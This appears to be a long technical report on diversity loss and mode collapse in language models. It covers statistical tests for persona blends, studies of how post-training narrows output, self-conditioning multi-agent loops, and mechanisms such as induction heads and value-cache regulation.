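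One check is the bimodality coefficient, which in large samples equals (skewness² + 1)/kurtosis. Skewness measures lopsidedness, and kurtosis measures how much of the variation comes from extreme values. A bell curve scores 0.33, an even spread scores 0.56, and two equal groups with no variation inside them score 1. Scores above 0.56 suggest more than one group, although a lopsided distribution with a single peak can score that high too.

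The other check, Hartigan's dip test, measures how far the data are from the closest distribution with a single peak. It can miss groups that overlap. In a simulation with 31,000 points, *Analyzing the fine structure of distributions* found that the test reliably detected two equal bell curves only once their means were about 2.4 standard deviations apart. If runs at each persona varied with a standard deviation of 0.4, the two groups would be 2.5 standard deviations apart, and ten or even a hundred runs would often be too few to detect them. Pfister, Schwarz and colleagues (2013) write in *Good things peak in pairs* that it is unclear which test should be the standard. With so few runs, the plot is more useful than either test.

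A run can also have a pull of 0.5 because it ended in a third persona, C, that is equally far from A and B. Its large off-axis drift would distinguish it from a blend. Even a perfect blend normally has some drift. In the earlier example with A at (1, 0) and B at (0, 1), the rescaled midpoint has a drift of 0.21. The best guide to how much drift to expect is a set of texts the model wrote when asked to mix A and B.

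### Texts that alternate between voices

An output might read, "We wait, and the waiting is the journey. Try these three quick stretches! Every stop is a small farewell. Download a podcast before you leave home!" The first and third sentences are in A's voice and the others are in B's. An embedding of the whole text would lie near the midpoint between A and B, as would the embedding of a text in which every sentence was both wistful and helpful.

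Embedding each sentence separately can distinguish the alternating text from a true blend. The sentences' pulls form two groups in the alternating text, near 0 and 1, and one group around 0.5 in a true blend. But a single sentence contains little evidence of style, so noise can merge two groups into one.

Research on texts with several authors indicates how hard the task is. In *Multi-author style detection with stylistic embeddings*, Sung, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to decide whether the author changes between two neighbouring sentences. Its inputs were the style embeddings of both sentences and the absolute difference between those embeddings. The test documents came from a competition and were assembled from Reddit comments. The scores are macro-F1, which averages performance on "change" and "no change", and a perfect score is 1.

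| Test documents | One sentence on each side | With several sentences on each side |
|---|---|---|
| Topics change with the author | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Same general topic, moderately similar styles | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| One topic, very similar styles | 0.76 | 0.77 |

A simple baseline that compared word counts by cosine similarity scored about 0.45 on all three. Another entry in the same competition, *Team "better_call_claude"* (2025), used a network that processed the whole sequence of sentences. Its score also fell as the topic became more uniform, from 0.92 to 0.83 to 0.72.

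These scores may overstate how well classifiers would do on personas. When Sung and colleagues switched to fan fiction, the score on documents of medium difficulty fell to 0.68, despite a much larger training set. They suspect that the classifiers for the Reddit documents had learned to spot transition words instead of style. They also note that stitched-together documents lack the smooth transitions of text that several authors wrote together. A model that switches voice within one answer would probably smooth the transitions too.

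Wider windows help when each voice lasts for several sentences. On the fan fiction, they raised the medium score from 0.68 to 0.71. But if the voice changes with every sentence, a four-sentence window contains both voices and again looks like a blend. Starting with single sentences and then widening the window works best.

Before trusting the result, the researcher should test the method on texts whose structure is known. One set alternates sentences by A and B on the same subject, and another contains texts the model wrote as deliberate blends. If the sentence-level plots for the two sets look alike, the method can't tell alternation from blending for these personas.

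### Reading the result

Noise shifts the measured pull, so 0, 0.5 and 1 are only approximate targets. To see what values to expect in practice, the researcher can measure the pull of new texts written by A, by B and as a deliberate blend. With more than two personas, the researcher can find the weighted average of all the reference points that is closest to the text, using nonnegative weights that add to 1. One weight near 1 indicates a single persona, while several sizeable weights suggest a blend.

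A stable blend counts as interpolation in something like the original sense only if it is also new. Aithal and colleagues used the term for samples that fall where the real data have almost no probability. The comparable check for a loop is whether single answers in fresh contexts already have pulls near 0.5. If many do, the blend is a persona the model had before the loop began, and runs that all end there have collapsed onto it.

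| Pulls of the final outputs | Later rounds of each run | Sentences within one output | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly all at the same end | Stay there | Mostly at that end | Mode collapse |
| Some near 0, others near 1 | Stay at the run's own end | Mostly at the run's own end | Per-run commitment |
| Some near 0, others near 1 | Keep crossing over | Mostly at one end at a time | Preserved diversity |
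| Near 0.5, with little drift | Stay there | One group around 0.5 | Mode interpolation, if fresh answers rarely look like this |
| Near 0.5, with little drift | Stay there | Two groups, near 0 and 1 | Alternating voices within each output |
| Any value, with large drift | Stay there | Far from both personas | A persona missing from the references, or gibberish |

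## Checking how narrow the model was before the loop began

A model that nearly always writes in persona A will still do so after 50 rounds of feedback. Every measure of convergence will be high, even though the loop has changed nothing. The no-feedback control, in which every answer comes from a fresh context, should therefore be run first.

### Using the fresh answers

If the model followed the two-persona calculation exactly, the share of runs ending in persona A would roughly equal A's share of the fresh answers. If 90 of 100 fresh answers are in A and 94 of 100 runs end there, chance could easily explain the difference. If only 55 fresh answers were in A, the same 94 runs would mean that the loop greatly favoured A. For shares near one half, two samples of 100 must differ by about 14 percentage points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

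Testing a model in fresh contexts can also explain why some runs never settle. *PICon* (2026) reset the conversation and repeated the same questions to test chatbots that play characters. DeepPersona scored 0.92 for consistency between sessions, and Consistent LLM scored 0.31. A loop built on Consistent LLM might keep changing character even if feedback had no effect.

Similarity scores for fresh answers need a reference point too. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) compared answers to open-ended prompts within and across more than 70 models, and concluded that they were strikingly alike. It used the similarity between answers to different prompts as its reference point. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) found that such pairs have a median cosine similarity of only 0.11, because they share no topic. Answers to the same prompt have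 a median of 0.70 to 0.72 even when they express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief.

In their own sample of 15 recent models, two answers by one model to the same prompt had an average similarity of 0.805, even without a loop. Some convergence remained under the stricter comparison. Pairs in the original study had a similarity above 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas. However, neither study had a human baseline.

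Counting choices avoids the problem of scale. For *The One-Word Census*, Tapan Parikh asked 105 models for one-word answers in 96 categories, usually eight times each. When asked for a tree, the models answered "oak" 95 per cent of the time. When the prompt was just "Pick a word", 46 per cent of answers were "serendipity". The models' answers were more concentrated than people's in 18 of the 20 categories with human data. A single word shows little of a model's voice, but a researcher can count personas in the same way by having a judge label the persona in each fresh answer.

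### From "Are bugs real?" to Grace Hopper

In the 2022 post from Conjecture, Janus also compared text-davinci-002 with davinci, an OpenAI base model. When asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with a slight preference for 42. Text-davinci-002 strongly preferred 97, but its choices became much more even when the prompt had it imitate a Python interpreter. Because narrowness depends on the prompt, the control should use the same instruction as the loop.

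Janus spent months telling dozens of people that reinforcement learning from human feedback caused the behaviour, and later corrected the post's account of how OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002. The post also includes an anecdote from the researcher Paul Christiano about a model that OpenAI had trained too hard on a reward for positive sentiment. Whatever story the model continued, the characters ended up at a wedding party. Reinforcement learning may therefore be one of several methods that can produce attractors.

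Mohammadi (2024), in *Creativity Has Left the Chat*, compared a base model, Llama-2-7B, with its post-trained version by having each complete "Grace Hopper was" 200 times at a temperature of 1. On a two-dimensional map of the embeddings, the base model's completions were scattered, while the post-trained model's formed four clusters. The average cosine similarity between completions, calculated from word counts, was 0.16 for the base model and 0.35 for the post-trained one.

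Mohammadi then changed the start of the second sentence in one of the post-trained model's descriptions from "She was" to "She was not". The model wrote a few improbable words to accommodate the change, then returned to one of its usual descriptions. When each model generated 100 customers, the post-trained model's were all between 28 and 35 and had only six of the 16 Myers-Briggs personality types. The base model's customers ranged in age from under 10 to nearly 70 and covered all 16 types.

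This evidence comes from one small pair of models. The t-SNE mapping can exaggerate gaps between groups, and the return after a perturbation is a single illustration with no success rate. Still, the evidence shows that a loop might inherit narrowness from the model. If the runs together ended in all four descriptions, they would not have collapsed, however alike the texts looked.

### Where training narrows the output

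Finding out which stage of post-training affected diversity requires measuring the model after each stage, as well as comparing the base model with the finished assistant. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) did this for Olmo 3, an open model family, in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, using 16 independent answers per prompt on 15 tasks. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on example answers, and direct preference optimisation trains it on pairs of better and worse answers. The table gives each stage's effect on diversity of meaning, as a percentage of the base model's.

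| Stage | Think version | Instruct version |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | −62 | −38 |
| Direct preference optimisation | −4 | −23 |
| Reinforcement learning | +4 | −5 |
| Remaining diversity | 38 | 34 |

The Think version was trained on the written reasoning of two other models, while the Instruct version was trained on broader sources. That may explain why Think lost more diversity at the first stage, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the sources because Instruct's fine-tuning started from the already narrowed Think model. Versions that received only reinforcement learning kept 93 per cent of the base model's diversity.

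Some of the lost variety consisted of mistakes. When Karouzos and colleagues compared only correct answers, less than 10 per cent of the decline remained on one programming test, but 83 per cent remained on a test of following instructions. Stories have no simple standard of correctness. The effective number of different stories, measured by the Vendi score, fell from 6.9 to about 2.6, although a judge model preferred the new stories more than 97 per cent of the time. A measure of varied wording rose at the same time, so counting different words in the fresh answers would have missed the narrowing.

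In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) argue that fine-tuning mostly reveals preferences the base model already had. They fine-tuned the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on about a thousand examples, including 30 metaphors, but none about the five topics they planned to test. The model still favoured a particular comparison for four of the five. They then added one metaphor per topic. When the added metaphor used the comparison the model already favoured, that comparison rose to between 48 and 92 per cent of answers. When the added metaphor was implausible, such as time as a sandwich, the model did not adopt it, and it still compared time to a river in 48 per cent of answers.

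Fortier and colleagues found that five to seven copies of an implausible metaphor were enough to teach it to a model, so their conclusion that fine-tuning can amplify convergence but not introduce it is too strong. They also found that suitable prompts make base models converge. A base model therefore isn't automatically a diverse baseline, and its prompt has to resemble the one in the loop.

### Why raters might prefer the familiar

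Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose a cause in the preference data. People tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process, so raters may favour a typical answer over an equally good unusual one. Zhang and colleagues call this typicality bias. They model the reward for an answer y as its true quality plus a bonus for being probable under the base model:

reward(y) = quality(y) + α log p(y)

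Here p(y) is the base model's probability and α is the strength of the bias. Reinforcement learning from human feedback usually maximises this reward minus a penalty, with weight β, for moving away from the base model. The known solution multiplies p(y) by e raised to the power reward(y)/β. The bonus contributes a factor of p(y) raised to the power α/β, so the trained model's probabilities are proportional to:

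p(y)^γ × exp(quality(y)/β), where γ = 1 + α/β

If several answers are equally good, only the first factor distinguishes them. Suppose the base model gives two equally good jokes probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. If α and β are both 0.5, then γ is 2 and the split becomes 69 to 31, the same as sampling whole answers at a temperature of 0.5. If β is instead 0.1, γ is 6 and the split becomes 92 to 8. A small bias can therefore cause severe narrowing when the penalty is weak. This sharpening also pulls a loop towards the more likely output.

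For evidence, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which raters scored correctness and helpfulness separately. They took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness scores. The answer that a base model found more probable tended to get the higher helpfulness score, with an estimated α of 0.57 using one base model and 0.65 using another. But the more probable answer may also have been better in other ways, such as clarity, in which case part of α reflects a sensible preference.

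Typicality bias can't explain all of the narrowing. When Zhang and colleagues tracked Tulu 3, a family of open models, through training, diversity on poems fell from 45.4 per cent in the base model to 20.8 after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8 after preference training. About 70 per cent of the loss therefore came before preference training. Pure sharpening would also preserve the base model's ranking of equally good options, so it would have strengthened davinci's slight preference for 42, but text-davinci-002 preferred 97.

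### Asking for several answers at once

Zhang and colleagues propose a remedy called verbalized sampling, in which the user asks the model for five answers with a probability for each. The most likely response to "Tell me a joke about coffee" is one particular joke, while the most likely response to a request for five jokes is a varied list. The diversity scores below are 100 × (1 − the average cosine similarity between answers), calculated from 30 answers per prompt.

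| Task | One answer at a time | Five at a time | Five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Stories | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Jokes | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |

Values in the last column are 1.6 to 2.1 times those in the first, but asking for five answers without probabilities achieves 59 to 89 per cent of that gain. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that verbalized sampling did no better overall than asking for many answers directly. On simple questions with up to 100 answers, GPT-4o's coverage was 93 per cent with the direct request and 87 per cent when it was also asked for probabilities. Llama 8B's coverage was 92 and 94 per cent, respectively.

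Asking for a list of answers can reveal whether a missing persona is still available. If persona B never appears in single answers but does appear in lists, the model can still write as B. But a list can't replace the independent samples, because the model writes the second answer with the first in its context, which makes the list a short self-conditioning loop.

Higher embedding diversity may also overstate the variety of ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet who avoids clichés. This spread the embeddings over many more dimensions, but the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, a change that could easily be due to chance.

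### Assigning a different persona to every answer

The control can also test whether a model keeps personas distinct when a prompt asks for them. In *The Chameleon's Limit*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 1,144 personas from 26 attributes, including age, country, politics, hobbies and appearance. Eight post-trained models played each persona and rated the 44 statements in a personality questionnaire from 1 to 5. The researchers compared the results with answers from 2,058 people in the United States.

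Each set of answers is a point in a 44-dimensional space. Xiao and colleagues drew a sphere around every human point, just large enough to reach a fixed number of human neighbours. Coverage is the share of these spheres that contain at least one simulated persona. Complexity estimates how many independent directions the points vary in locally. Both measures are necessary because simulated personas that all lie along a single line could still fall inside many spheres.

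Fidelity is the rank correlation between a persona's assigned level on a trait (low, neutral or high) and its questionnaire score. The last column of the table gives the gap between the high and low groups in standard deviations.

| Population | Coverage | Complexity | Fidelity | High–low gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.00 | 14.4 | – | – |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.80 | 7.3 | 0.81 | 4.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.64 | 5.1 | 0.94 | 13.7 |
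| CoSER-Llama-8B | 0.16 | 4.6 | 0.80 | 4.1 |
| MiniMax-M2-Her | 0.06 | 22.3 | 0.41 | 1.1 |

No model matched people on both coverage and complexity. MiniMax-M2-Her, a role-play model, gave highly varied answers, but almost none were close to a real person's. CoSER-Llama-8B chose the neutral answer 84 per cent of the time. Adding more personas, up to 1,100, hardly helped. When the models introduced themselves in character, they mentioned gender 89 per cent of the time but social class only 23 per cent, which means many of the assigned differences never appeared in the text.

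Every model with a fidelity above 0.9 had a high–low gap of more than 6, partly because of how fidelity is measured. If the three levels are equally common, the highest possible correlation is about 0.94, which requires that the groups don't overlap. A model can achieve this by giving all the outgoing personas nearly the same extreme answers and all the shy ones the opposite answers, so that each persona matches its label but is exaggerated.

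Xiao and colleagues note that psychologists call a gap of 2 "huge", but that standard comes from comparing groups whose members vary widely. If people's scores follow a bell curve and we sort them into thirds by score, the top and bottom thirds are about 4 standard deviations apart. Qwen3-32B's gap of 13.7 is still far larger. The personas were deliberately unusual combinations of attributes, which may explain some of the shortfall in coverage. The study included no base models and none of the leading proprietary ones.

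The collapse is partial. In *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (2026), a classifier matched 33 per cent of texts to the correct one of 43 assigned personas, compared with 2 per cent by chance. The classifier used words and letter sequences, so it may have relied more on a persona's favourite subjects than on its voice.

Caricature can also distort the reference texts used to locate a blend. If prompted samples of A and B are more extreme than anything the model writes unprompted, an ordinary text by A might have a pull of 0.2 towards B, so a run that had settled on A would look slightly blended. Fresh, unprompted answers in A's voice make a better reference.

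### One narrow persona or an incoherent one

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist raised a different concern in a 2026 essay, which gwern.net's *‘AI mode collapse’ directory* lists as "LLM Assistant Personas Seem Increasingly Incoherent (Some Subjective Observations)". The essay reports impressions, so its claim is best treated as a hypothesis. The claim can be compatible with the evidence of narrowing, because an assistant could write nearly the same poem every time and nearly the same code review every time, yet sound like a different character in each task.

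Most of the trend data concern variety. In Parikh's census, answers from GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen models became more like other models' answers over successive releases, while those from Claude's fifth generation became less like them. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (2026) found that creative answers from different providers' models had become more alike over three years of releases. A model's answers can become more common while its voice becomes either more or less consistent.

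Two studies measure something closer to coherence. *Beyond "AI Language"* (2026) found that a model's texts within one domain generally vary less than one person's do. *PTCBENCH* (2026) found that models' answers to personality questions were stable under neutral conditions. Imagining a setting such as a bar or a workplace shifted their answers less than it shifts people's, but the answers of systems built from several agents shifted much more. These results are evidence against incoherence in single models, at least within one domain or on a questionnaire. They don't show whether voice has become less consistent from one release to the next.

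To test that, a researcher could give successive releases from one company the same prompts for several kinds of task, such as condolence letters, code reviews and political arguments. With about 50 fresh answers per prompt, a style encoder or judge could separate two kinds of variation:

| Variation in voice within a task | Difference in voice between tasks | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | One narrow, coherent persona |
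| Low | High | A separate narrow persona for each task |
| High | Low | Several personas that appear at random in every task |
| High | High | Several personas, with the task affecting which appears |

If nostalgebraist is right, newer releases should move away from the first row. People also write differently in a condolence letter than in a code review, so the test needs texts from human authors who have each done the same tasks as the model. The model's differences between tasks would count as incoherence only if they were larger than the differences within each person's writing.

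A second test could train a classifier to recognise each release by its style in some tasks, then try it on other tasks, where a coherent voice should still be recognisable. If newer releases were as easy to recognise as older ones within a task but harder to recognise across tasks, that would support the claim, while steady accuracy across tasks would count against it. The release that produced each text should be hidden from any human or model judges, because the claim began as an impression they might share.

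## Testing what drives the convergence

Comparing a loop's final outputs with fresh answers shows how much of the narrowness was already in the model. To find out what causes the rest, a researcher has to change the loop and see whether the runs still converge. Kong and colleagues tried 13 kinds of change, and another team intervened directly in a model's internal states.

### A thousand rounds without a topic

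In the standard set-up, three instances of one model shared a conversation with no task, roles or reward. Each instance's prompt included its name, a list of the others and a statement that it existed in "an infinite space with no constraints or rules". The instances spoke in random order each round, with a temperature of 0.9 and a limit of 200 tokens per turn. Each instance's context contained the most recent rounds and older passages that a search program retrieved from its stored history.

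OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-4-mini, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek-V3 and Phi-4 each completed three runs of 1,000 rounds. The distance from the first ten rounds levelled off at an average of 0.192 (95 per cent interval 0.165 to 0.220). The Vendi score fell by 0.020 on a scale with a maximum of 1 (95 per cent interval 0.003 to 0.038).

In the last 200 rounds, the models still introduced 0.70 new words per 100, twice as many as random draws from each run's own word frequencies would have produced.

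The level at which a run flattened out was partly predictable from its first 50 rounds. A curve fitted to those rounds predicted the average distance in the last 50 with a typical error of 0.060, and the predicted and actual levels had a correlation of 0.69. This fits the two-persona calculation, in which chance events in the first few rounds determine where a run ends.

In the comparison with six Reddit discussions, the average distance from the opening passage was 0.507 for people and 0.367 for models, and adjusting for the number of contributors barely changed the gap. Over a discussion, the people's Vendi score rose by 0.025 while the models' fell by 0.015. These opposite trends are more informative than the overall gap, although Reddit threads, unlike closed conversations, keep attracting new people.

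In the study's purest case of self-conditioning, a single instance talked to itself for 200 rounds. Its distance from the start also levelled off, so the plateau does not require a partner. That distance did not differ reliably from the distance with three speakers in any of the four models tested.

The partner did affect how closely separate runs agreed. Without a partner, Phi-4's runs were closer together by 0.28 and GPT-5.6 Luna's by 0.12. DeepSeek's runs were farther apart by 0.22, though this difference could be due to chance.

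### Changing one part of the loop

Most of the intervention experiments lasted 200 rounds, with three runs per model and condition. Temperature had the largest effect. As temperature rose from 0 to 2, Phi-4's vocabulary grew about 36-fold, while its average distance from the start fell from 0.15 to 0.02 and the distance between its runs fell from 0.45 to 0.02. GPT-4-mini showed the same pattern. Its vocabulary grew 21-fold, its average distance from the start fell from 0.11 to 0.03, and the distance between its runs fell from 0.27 to 0.04.

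At a temperature of 2, the transcripts contained fragments of several languages mixed with computer code. Since gibberish can make runs look alike, we can't use these runs to judge whether more randomness would make coherent text more varied. Runs generally moved farthest from their start at intermediate temperatures, but the differences between 0.5, 0.9 and 1.2 were too uncertain to establish a pattern for any one model.

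More surprisingly, Phi-4's runs were farther apart at temperature zero than at any other temperature, even though greedy decoding should make runs identical. Each run gave its speakers different names, and these small differences in the opening text were apparently enough to make the runs diverge. The two-persona calculation predicted that all greedy runs would end in A only because it gave them all the same starting odds.

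The table shows how some of the other interventions changed the average distances. A positive number means more diversity.

| Intervention | Model | Distance from start | Distance between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three different models in one conversation | GPT-4-mini, DeepSeek-V3, Phi-4 | −0.01 | −0.09 |
| Uncensored variant | Cydonia-24B | −0.04 | −0.11 |
| Uncensored variant | Noromaid-20B | +0.01 | +0.10 |
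| Steering against sycophancy | Llama 3 8B | +0.02 | +0.01 |
| Penalty for resembling recent text | Llama 3 8B | −0.03 | −0.11 |
| Unrelated text inserted every 30 rounds | GPT-4-mini | +0.05 | −0.02 |
| Training with a reward for diversity | Qwen-7B | +0.40 | +0.26 |

The steering experiment tested whether runs converge because models tend to agree with whoever is speaking (sycophancy). The researchers used 2,000 survey questions to compare the model's internal activity for answers that matched the user's stance with its activity for answers that didn't. They then subtracted the average difference from one layer's activity while the model generated text.

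On 300 other questions, this reduced the model's preference for the matching answer by 58 per cent. It also made the model prone to disagreeing. For example, when asked whether it agreed that 2 + 2 = 4, the model began its answer with "No", then explained that the sum was a fact.

Inserting text tested whether a disruption could move a run out of its settled state. Runs moved away briefly, then returned, as a run near an attractor should. But the inserted passages never entered the stored history. The history still contained the old conversation, which could also explain the return.

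Only the diversity reward reliably raised either distance. At every turn, Qwen-7B wrote six candidate messages, and training favoured those that differed from the last two rounds, the start of the run and what the other speakers had just written. The only safeguard against nonsense was a penalty for straying from the original model, and it was too weak. One run kept repeating "next" and its Chinese equivalent, and another kept repeating "mathematical". These differences in repeated words account for the greater distance between runs, and most of the gain in distance from the start came from the single early jump described earlier.

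### What a failed remedy can rule out

Kong and colleagues conclude that sycophancy and safety training don't explain the convergence. The steering result is the better evidence for this, but it doesn't rule out a large effect. With three runs on each side, the 95 per cent interval for steering's effect on distance from the start runs from about −0.04 to +0.085. The same model averaged 0.144 without intervention, so the upper end would be an increase of more than half.

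Other comparisons have the same weakness. For GPT-4-mini, an intervention had to change the distance from the start by roughly 0.08 to stand out from chance, and the model's usual distance was only about 0.12. Three runs are therefore enough to detect a large change, such as the effect of a temperature of 2, but not a moderate one. They are even less useful for estimating how often each ending occurs, because if two personas were equally likely, all three runs would end in the same one a quarter of the time.

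Averaging across models recovers some of the lost precision. Of the 14 interventions tested on all four standard models, two stand out. A prompt that told models not to repeat earlier themes increased the distance from the start in every model, by an average of 0.054 with a standard error of about 0.019. AutoGen, a different program for organising the conversation, increased it in three of the four, by an average of 0.085 with a standard error of 0.027. On average, neither intervention increased the distance between separate runs. The best two of 14 will look good partly by luck, so these are candidates for a larger test, but they are a reason not to assume that interventions without a significant effect have no effect.

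Even a precise null result would apply only to the version of the remedy that was tried, because a cause can have a threshold below which it must fall before the effect changes. In the two-persona example, a maximiser conditioned only on its last output gets stuck in A whenever A's prior is above about 0.78. Lowering the prior from 0.95 to 0.80 would remove much of the cause, but the maximiser would still get stuck. Reducing sycophancy by 58 per cent might fail for the same reason.

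The uncensored models are even weaker evidence. Kong and colleagues compared them with the average of other standard models, not with censored versions of the same models, so the comparison can't separate any effect of removing safety training from other differences between the models. The uncensored models could also have kept other effects of post-training, such as a bias towards typical answers. Base models would be a cleaner test because they haven't been post-trained.

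Some interventions changed two things at once. The penalty for resembling recent text was meant to push the model toward new text, but the procedure always chose the highest-scoring token, so it also removed random sampling. Runs with the penalty ended up closer together, and the loss of randomness could be the reason.

More importantly, none of the 13 interventions removed the feedback. One condition removed the long-term memory, but the model could still see the latest rounds. Every block also responded to the same standing prompt, which would keep the text similar even if the model had never seen its own output. The experiment lacked the control described earlier, in which many fresh answers to the same prompt are grouped into blocks of the same size. If those blocks were also about 0.19 apart, feedback would have added nothing to the measured similarity.

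The plateau is also weaker evidence of narrowing than the falling Vendi score, because a run can settle while its content becomes more varied. *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) found that in debates between models, the centre of the discussion moved less each round while the proposals around it spread out. The Vendi score measures variety directly, but its fall of 0.020 was small and the interval nearly reached zero.

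### Separate runs and separate models

Kong and colleagues' figures suggest something closer to per-run commitment, at least for two models: each run stayed much closer to its own start than to other runs. The paper instead describes the distance between runs as consistently low. At the standard temperature, the published averages and regression results imply that Phi-4's runs were about 0.36 apart at the same stage, while each was on average only about 0.17 from its own first ten rounds. For GPT-4-mini, the distances are about 0.29 and 0.12.

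A file compression test supports the same conclusion. Late text compressed better when the program could refer to earlier text from the same run than when it could refer to text from another run by the same model, and this gap grew over time. So each run was becoming more predictable from its own past in particular. But both results could reflect differences in subject just as easily as differences in voice.

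Different models also remained distinct. Kong and colleagues trained a classifier on short conversations to identify which of the five main models had written a text, then applied it to the 1,000-round runs. It was right 97 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent by chance. Its accuracy rose from 93 per cent in the first 200 rounds to 99 per cent in the last 200, so the models became easier to tell apart as the conversations went on.

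In four models, the text shifted from statements towards questions, but the tone changed in different ways. GPT-5.6 Luna became more detached, while the others became warmer. So whatever drives the convergence doesn't lead all models to the same kind of text.

### Copying and induction heads

Kong and colleagues favour the explanation that feedback amplifies whatever is already common in the conversation. As one piece of evidence, they tracked the most common and rarest words from the early rounds. After 200 rounds, 92 per cent of the common words were still in use, compared with 17 per cent of the rare ones.

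Much of that gap would appear without any narrowing. To count as surviving to the end, a word had to occur in the final ten rounds. Even in a conversation that isn't changing, a word that occurs once every 40 rounds on average has only about a 22 per cent chance of occurring in any particular ten. The 17 per cent figure would need to be compared with a simulation of steady text before it could count as evidence of loss.

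The proposed mechanism involves attention heads, the parts of a language model that let each token draw on information from earlier ones. An induction head is an attention head that copies the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. If the context contains "the bus was late" and the text has reached "the bus" again, the head makes "was" more likely.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) explains how a pair of heads does this. A head in an earlier layer adds information about the previous token to each token's internal vector, so the vector for "was" contains information about "bus". When the model reaches the second "bus", a head in a later layer attends to "was" because its vector contains that information, and raises the probability that "was" comes next. The operation takes two layers because "was" and the second "bus" initially have no information in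 common, as *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) points out.

Researchers find these heads by giving a model a random sequence of tokens twice in a row. Knowledge of language doesn't help predict random tokens, so if a head consistently attends to the token that followed the current one the first time, it must be matching the pattern. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) uses the average strength of this attention as a head's induction score.

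Kong and colleagues identified induction heads in Llama 3 8B in this way, then ran transcripts of the conversations through the model. They looked for tokens that had occurred before and were usually followed by the same token. The four strongest heads placed 0.214 of their attention on places where the usual token had followed and 0.129 on places where a different token had.

The model's predictions also favoured the usual successor. In 759 such cases, its score was on average 3.92 higher than that of the alternatives, which makes it about 50 times as probable. It was the model's top prediction 61 per cent of the time. The model favoured it more in rounds where the heads attended to it more strongly, with a correlation of 0.62.

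Some evidence suggests that this copying strengthens as the conversation goes on. Attention to the usual successor rose over the analysed rounds in the four strongest heads, and a trend that large would occur by chance about 4 per cent of the time. The model's weights were fixed throughout, so the increase must have come from changes in the text, perhaps because later text was more repetitive. The stronger copying could therefore be a result of convergence rather than its cause.

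A preference for the usual continuation does not require induction heads, because any good predictor, including the ideal Bayesian one, would expect a phrase to continue as it usually has. A researcher therefore has to switch the heads off to show that they are responsible.

In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) disabled the heads that copy individual tokens within a prompt. Models then began to paraphrase text that they would otherwise have repeated word for word. A separate group of heads copies whole words by meaning and supports translation between languages. These concept-level heads may matter more for a loop whose vocabulary keeps growing while its subject narrows.

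Token-level copying better explains conversations that end in exact repetition. In *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact* (2025), most, but not all, conversations between two models reached a point where each repeated the other's last message, and they usually continued that way until the 25-turn limit.

The same method would work on a self-conditioning loop. One set of runs would remove the model's token-level heads, another its concept-level heads, and a third the same number of randomly chosen heads. If the outputs stopped converging in meaning only when the concept-level heads were removed, that would be strong evidence that concept copying is a cause. If they kept converging in all three sets, other parts of the model would have to be causing the convergence.

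### Damping the slow directions

In *Escaping Mode Collapse in LLM Generation via Geometric Regulation*, Du and Tanaka-Ishii (2026) argue that text collapses when the model's internal state becomes confined to a small, low-dimensional region. They tested this proposed mechanism by intervening on it.

Their toy model shows how this can happen. A point jumps at random towards the left or right of a plane, and the average of all its past positions tilts the odds of the next jump. At high temperatures the point keeps visiting both sides. Below a critical temperature, a chance streak of jumps to the left makes more of them likely, and the point never comes back. Different runs of the model may get stuck on different sides, which this report calls per-run commitment. Shrinking the accumulated average by one part in 10,000 at each step is enough to free the point.

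To detect such confinement in a language model, Du and Tanaka-Ishii measure correlation dimension. They record the model's next-token log-probabilities at every step, treat each record as a point and count the share of pairs, C(ε), that lie within a distance ε of each other. The dimension is the d in:

C(ε) ∝ ε^d

If the points lie along a line, doubling ε doubles the number of pairs within distance ε of each other, so d is 1. If they fill a plane, the number quadruples and d is 2. Normal text has a much higher dimension, and the paper counts a passage as collapsed when d drops to 8 or below.

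The measure picks up repeated sentence patterns as well as exact repetition. One passage about the philosopher Martin Heidegger kept reusing the same pattern with a new abstract noun each time. The researchers also adjusted the temperature continuously to keep the next token's uncertainty constant. Text still collapsed when they set that uncertainty too low, so collapse doesn't require the model to become increasingly certain.

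The proposed remedy, Reinforced Mode Regulation, acts on the value cache, the store of vectors that attention heads retrieve from earlier tokens. To find directions in which these vectors hardly change from one token to the next, it calculates the correlation between successive tokens along each direction. Where the correlation exceeds 0.8, it shrinks the vectors' component along that direction, and it does so less for older tokens than for recent ones.

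The main tests used Qwen3-4B-Base, a small base model, to continue the Heidegger text for 1,000 tokens:

| Setting | Standard decoding, not collapsed | With regulation, not collapsed |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0.7 | 8% | 56% |
| Uncertainty fixed at 1.0 nats | 5% | 33% |

An uncertainty of 1.0 nats corresponds to an even choice among about 2.7 tokens. As a control, Du and Tanaka-Ishii damped the same number of randomly chosen directions equally strongly. This worked less well, so the choice of direction matters. The induction-head study lacks this kind of evidence.

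With regulation, the share of passages that didn't collapse over 4,000 tokens at a temperature of 1 rose from 6 to 99 per cent. Raising the temperature to 1.2 without regulation increased the share only to 55 per cent. The method also maintained a higher dimension on most of 60 other texts and in two post-trained models. Those models resisted collapse slightly better than the base model, whereas post-training usually reduces variety across fresh answers. The two kinds of narrowing therefore probably have partly different causes.

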